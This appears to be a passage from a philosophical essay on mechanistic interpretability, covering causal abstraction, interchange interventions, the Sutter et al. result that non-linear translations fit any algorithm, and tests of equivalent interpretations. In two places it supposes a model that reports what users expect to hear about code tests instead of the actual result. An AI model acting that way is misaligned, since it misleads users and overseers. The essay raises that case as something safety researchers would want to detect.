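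and we read y = 0 as "yes". If both pairs match, y is 0. If both differ, the second number inside the brackets is −1.98, so y is again 0. If only one pair matches, y is 0.01, which means "no". (The 0.99 needs its minus sign, or the network would get two differing pairs wrong.)

The network gives the right answers, but does it use the algorithm? An interchange intervention is a way to find out:

1. Run the network on a pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces. It answers "yes".
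2. Run it on two different shapes and two matching faces, and record h₁ and h₂. One of them is now 1.
3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values. Now d is 1 and e is 0, so the network answers "no".
4. Do the same to the algorithm. With B₁ taken from the second input and B₂ from the first, it also answers "no".

The results agree, as they do for every other choice of inputs. The proposal that h₁ alone corresponds to B₁ would have failed the test. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the shapes differ but h₁ is still 0, so copying h₁ changes nothing, whereas the algorithm's answer changes to "no".

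An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that for every intervention i that ω covers

τ(result of i in the network) = result of ω(i) in the algorithm

Researchers usually measure how closely a network fits by the percentage of interchange interventions after which it gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

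The example is unusual in that particular units correspond to B₁ and B₂. When Geiger and several co-authors trained a network on the task, they could find no set of units that corresponded to these variables. They found a match only after rotating the layer, which means replacing its numbers with new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. Trained networks tend to spread information over many units, as Network A did, so Chalmers's requirement that each part occupy its own physical region is too strict for these networks. But he also warned that without some requirement of independence, his structured automata would be no harder to find than Putnam's.

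### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something close to what Chalmers feared. They allowed the translation to re-describe each layer in any way at all, provided that the original numbers can be recovered from the new ones. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can;
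- no layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different hidden states;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that would produce it;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use only values some input could produce. Each hidden state corresponds to only one input, so the proof can use a translation that in effect looks up the input, computes the algorithm's variables, and writes them into the new coordinates. When someone swaps a value, the translation can map the result back to a hidden state that gives the required answer, because the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The translation itself does the algorithm's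 computation, much as the unrestricted rules for reading digits did when a single number encoded 13 unrelated decisions.

This creates a problem for attributing beliefs to a model. Suppose that in every case under study, a model correctly reports whether some code failed its test. One algorithm might store the test result and report it. Another might infer what the user expects to hear, which in these cases is always the truth, and report that. If the assumptions hold, both algorithms are causal abstractions of the model and pass every interchange intervention, so we can't use those interventions to determine which one the model uses.

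Sutter and colleagues also looked for such translations by training small invertible networks. One task was to complete a text in which, for instance, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names recur and then uses that order to choose a name. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers. With non-linear translations, 100% of interventions gave the answer that the algorithm predicted, even in untrained, randomly initialised models. These untrained models can't do the task, so the experiment goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can. In an untrained network for the same-or-different task, the figure was over 80%.

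Linear translations, which can only rotate or reflect the list of numbers, gave different results. In the largest Pythia model, they came close to a perfect score only after full training, and they improved roughly as the model itself got better at the task. In the trained same-or-different network, they did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would ordinarily suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons in a usable form there. Non-linear translations did not show this difference between layers.

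Sutter and colleagues describe the translation in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that it fits the known cases so closely that nothing carries over to new ones. The translations they trained did work on new sentences, but failed when the names used for testing were different from those used for training. None of their translations could fit another algorithm, which does the same-or-different task and starts by copying the first shape. The score stayed near 50%, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their translations. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard the translations are to find, which is fair for this algorithm but not for the one about names.

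### Restricting the translations

An obvious response is to allow only linear translations. If weighted sums are enough to read information off a layer, later parts of the system can probably read it too. Geiger and colleagues mention this reason, which resembles Harding's reason for preferring simple probes.

The linear assumption has exceptions, however. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store the sequence in nested layers, like those of an onion, with the size of a number marking an item's position. No linear translation finds the separate items. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large language model that has finished its initial training, but nothing rules one out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption because of their results, but admit that they cannot give an argument for it. Researchers who relax the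 assumption have no principle for deciding how much complexity to accept in return for a better fit.

The semantic objector will ask whether this restriction has anything to do with the meaning of "belief". Smolin and Wilder's restriction did, because it required a higher degree of belief to make a favourable bet more likely, and anyone who denied this would not be talking about degrees of belief. But nobody understands "belief" to imply linearity. At most, the word implies that a belief is available to the rest of the system, so that it can guide speech and action. Linearity is then an engineer's estimate of what is available, and researchers should abandon it for any network whose later layers demonstrably use information in some other way.

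### Natural properties

Newman saw that one could resist his argument by saying that only some relations are "real". The set {(coin, teapot), (teapot, Mars)} would not be one of them, and neither would Putnam's state a, which groups together whatever the rock was doing in alternate minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi have defended Ramsey sentences this way, by limiting the variables to properties that are natural or causally significant. Demopoulos objected that theories can make important claims about relations that are not natural, and that people can understand a theory without taking a view on which relations are natural.

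Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw the line objectively, which he thinks is necessary if having a mind is an objective matter. In a language model, it is hard even to say which candidates are more natural. A single activation seems a more natural quantity than a weighted sum of 4,096 of them, but the model's output often depends on weighted sums rather than on single activations.

This reply follows more plausibly from the meaning of the word than linearity does, but only if the word is defined by a hidden nature. Such a definition excludes gerrymandered states from the start, though it brings back the difficulty of choosing a level at which to compare people and networks. On a pure role definition, any combination of physical states that really had all the right causes and effects would be a belief, however strange, because functionalists have always said that it doesn't matter what the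 state is made of.

### Letting new cases decide

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the theorem. In their view, a system implements an algorithm if any translation, however contorted, makes the interventions match. Such a translation has some use, since it specifies how to intervene on the system to get each result the algorithm predicts. But they hold that a genuine implementation can still explain very little.

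Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that does the same-or-different task without separately computing whether the faces match. It computes whether the shapes match, and it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. But we can recover whether the faces match, because they match exactly when the first result and the final answer are the same. A translation therefore exists under which this circuit implements the ordinary algorithm. Most people would still hesitate to say that a child who solved the task like this was representing whether the faces matched. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this reluctance is about what makes a good explanation, not about what the circuit implements.

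Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in cases we have not examined. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces does so by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. By the same standard, the translations for the Pythia models explain little, because they failed when the names were new. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which linear translations helped to predict how a model would do on variants of a task. For instance, a model that correctly judges whether a price lies between two numbers may or may not do so when the price is in Turkish lira. It tended to be right when it applied the procedure it already used to the new question.

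Generalisation also helps us decide when a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network follows the ordinary algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as a match. We could say that it misrepresents those faces, or we could add the exception to the algorithm, which would then fit the network perfectly and leave no mistake to explain. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we can describe the network as misrepresenting something only if we sometimes prefer a simpler description that fits less well. If we always chose the best fit, no system would ever have a false belief, and a state that can't be false fails Harding's third test. When the simpler description predicts well in new cases, we have a reason to call the exception a mistake.

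Of the three restrictions, the demand for generalisation seems closest to what people mean by "belief". If a woman believes that it will rain, people expect her to take an umbrella, but also to postpone painting the fence and to advise a visitor against a picnic, although nobody listed these cases when they learnt the word. The role they have in mind therefore includes cases not yet observed. A state that matches the observed cases only because somebody chose a translation to make it match does not fit that role, so part of the demand for generalisation comes from the meaning of the word.

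The investigator supplies the rest by choosing new cases, and different choices can favour different descriptions. The algorithm that reports a test result and the one that reports what the user expects will give different outputs as soon as users start to expect the wrong result. A safety researcher will want to test that case, while someone who only needs the model to summarise test logs for well-informed engineers may never have a reason to. Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence on the investigator. They expect the right restrictions on translations to differ between brains and networks and between tasks, and they hold that claims about representation are tied to what we want to explain. Where descriptions agree about every case that matters to the meaning of "belief", there may be no definite answer to which state the word names. This indefiniteness is more limited than the one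 in the semantic objection, and new experiments can reduce it.

### When two interpretations are the same

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), by contrast, argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's learned structure contains a unique, privileged explanation of its behaviour. In their view, a person's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This test is stricter than matching outputs, and it would rule out an explanation whose steps come in the wrong order. But checking whether a step such as "the faces match" agrees with a list of activations requires a translation between the two, which again raises the question of which translations to allow.

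Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the opposite assumption. They cite a 2025 result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that one circuit (the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits. They therefore ask whether two networks share an interpretation, which doesn't require anyone to name the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

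To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether the network's hidden states resemble those of its own variants more than the other network's states do. Two sets of states resemble each other if a linear formula can convert one into the other. The score is 0 if a network always resembles its own variants more, and 1 if there is no such tendency.

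They first tested the method on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high for similarity. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and a sorting network compared with a counting network averaged 0.01. On the kind of task that Sutter and colleagues used, in which a model has to supply the right name, the average similarity score was 0.73 among Pythia models, 0.92 among GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task.

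The results suggest that researchers can detect real differences in how networks work without first deciding what to call the networks' states. The theorem still applies, though. Sun and Toneva note that if every translation is allowed and the interpretation does not specify the intermediate steps, any circuit counts as implementing it. Their notion of equivalence depends on a limited set of translations and a chosen level of detail, and their test of resemblance is linear.

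"Has the same interpretation as" works rather like Putnam's "is the same liquid as". Researchers could use a model whose handling of test results they understand well as their sample, and ask whether another model handles them the same way. Sun and Toneva have to choose a measure of similarity before they can compare two networks, whereas Putnam left chemists to discover which similarities between liquids matter.
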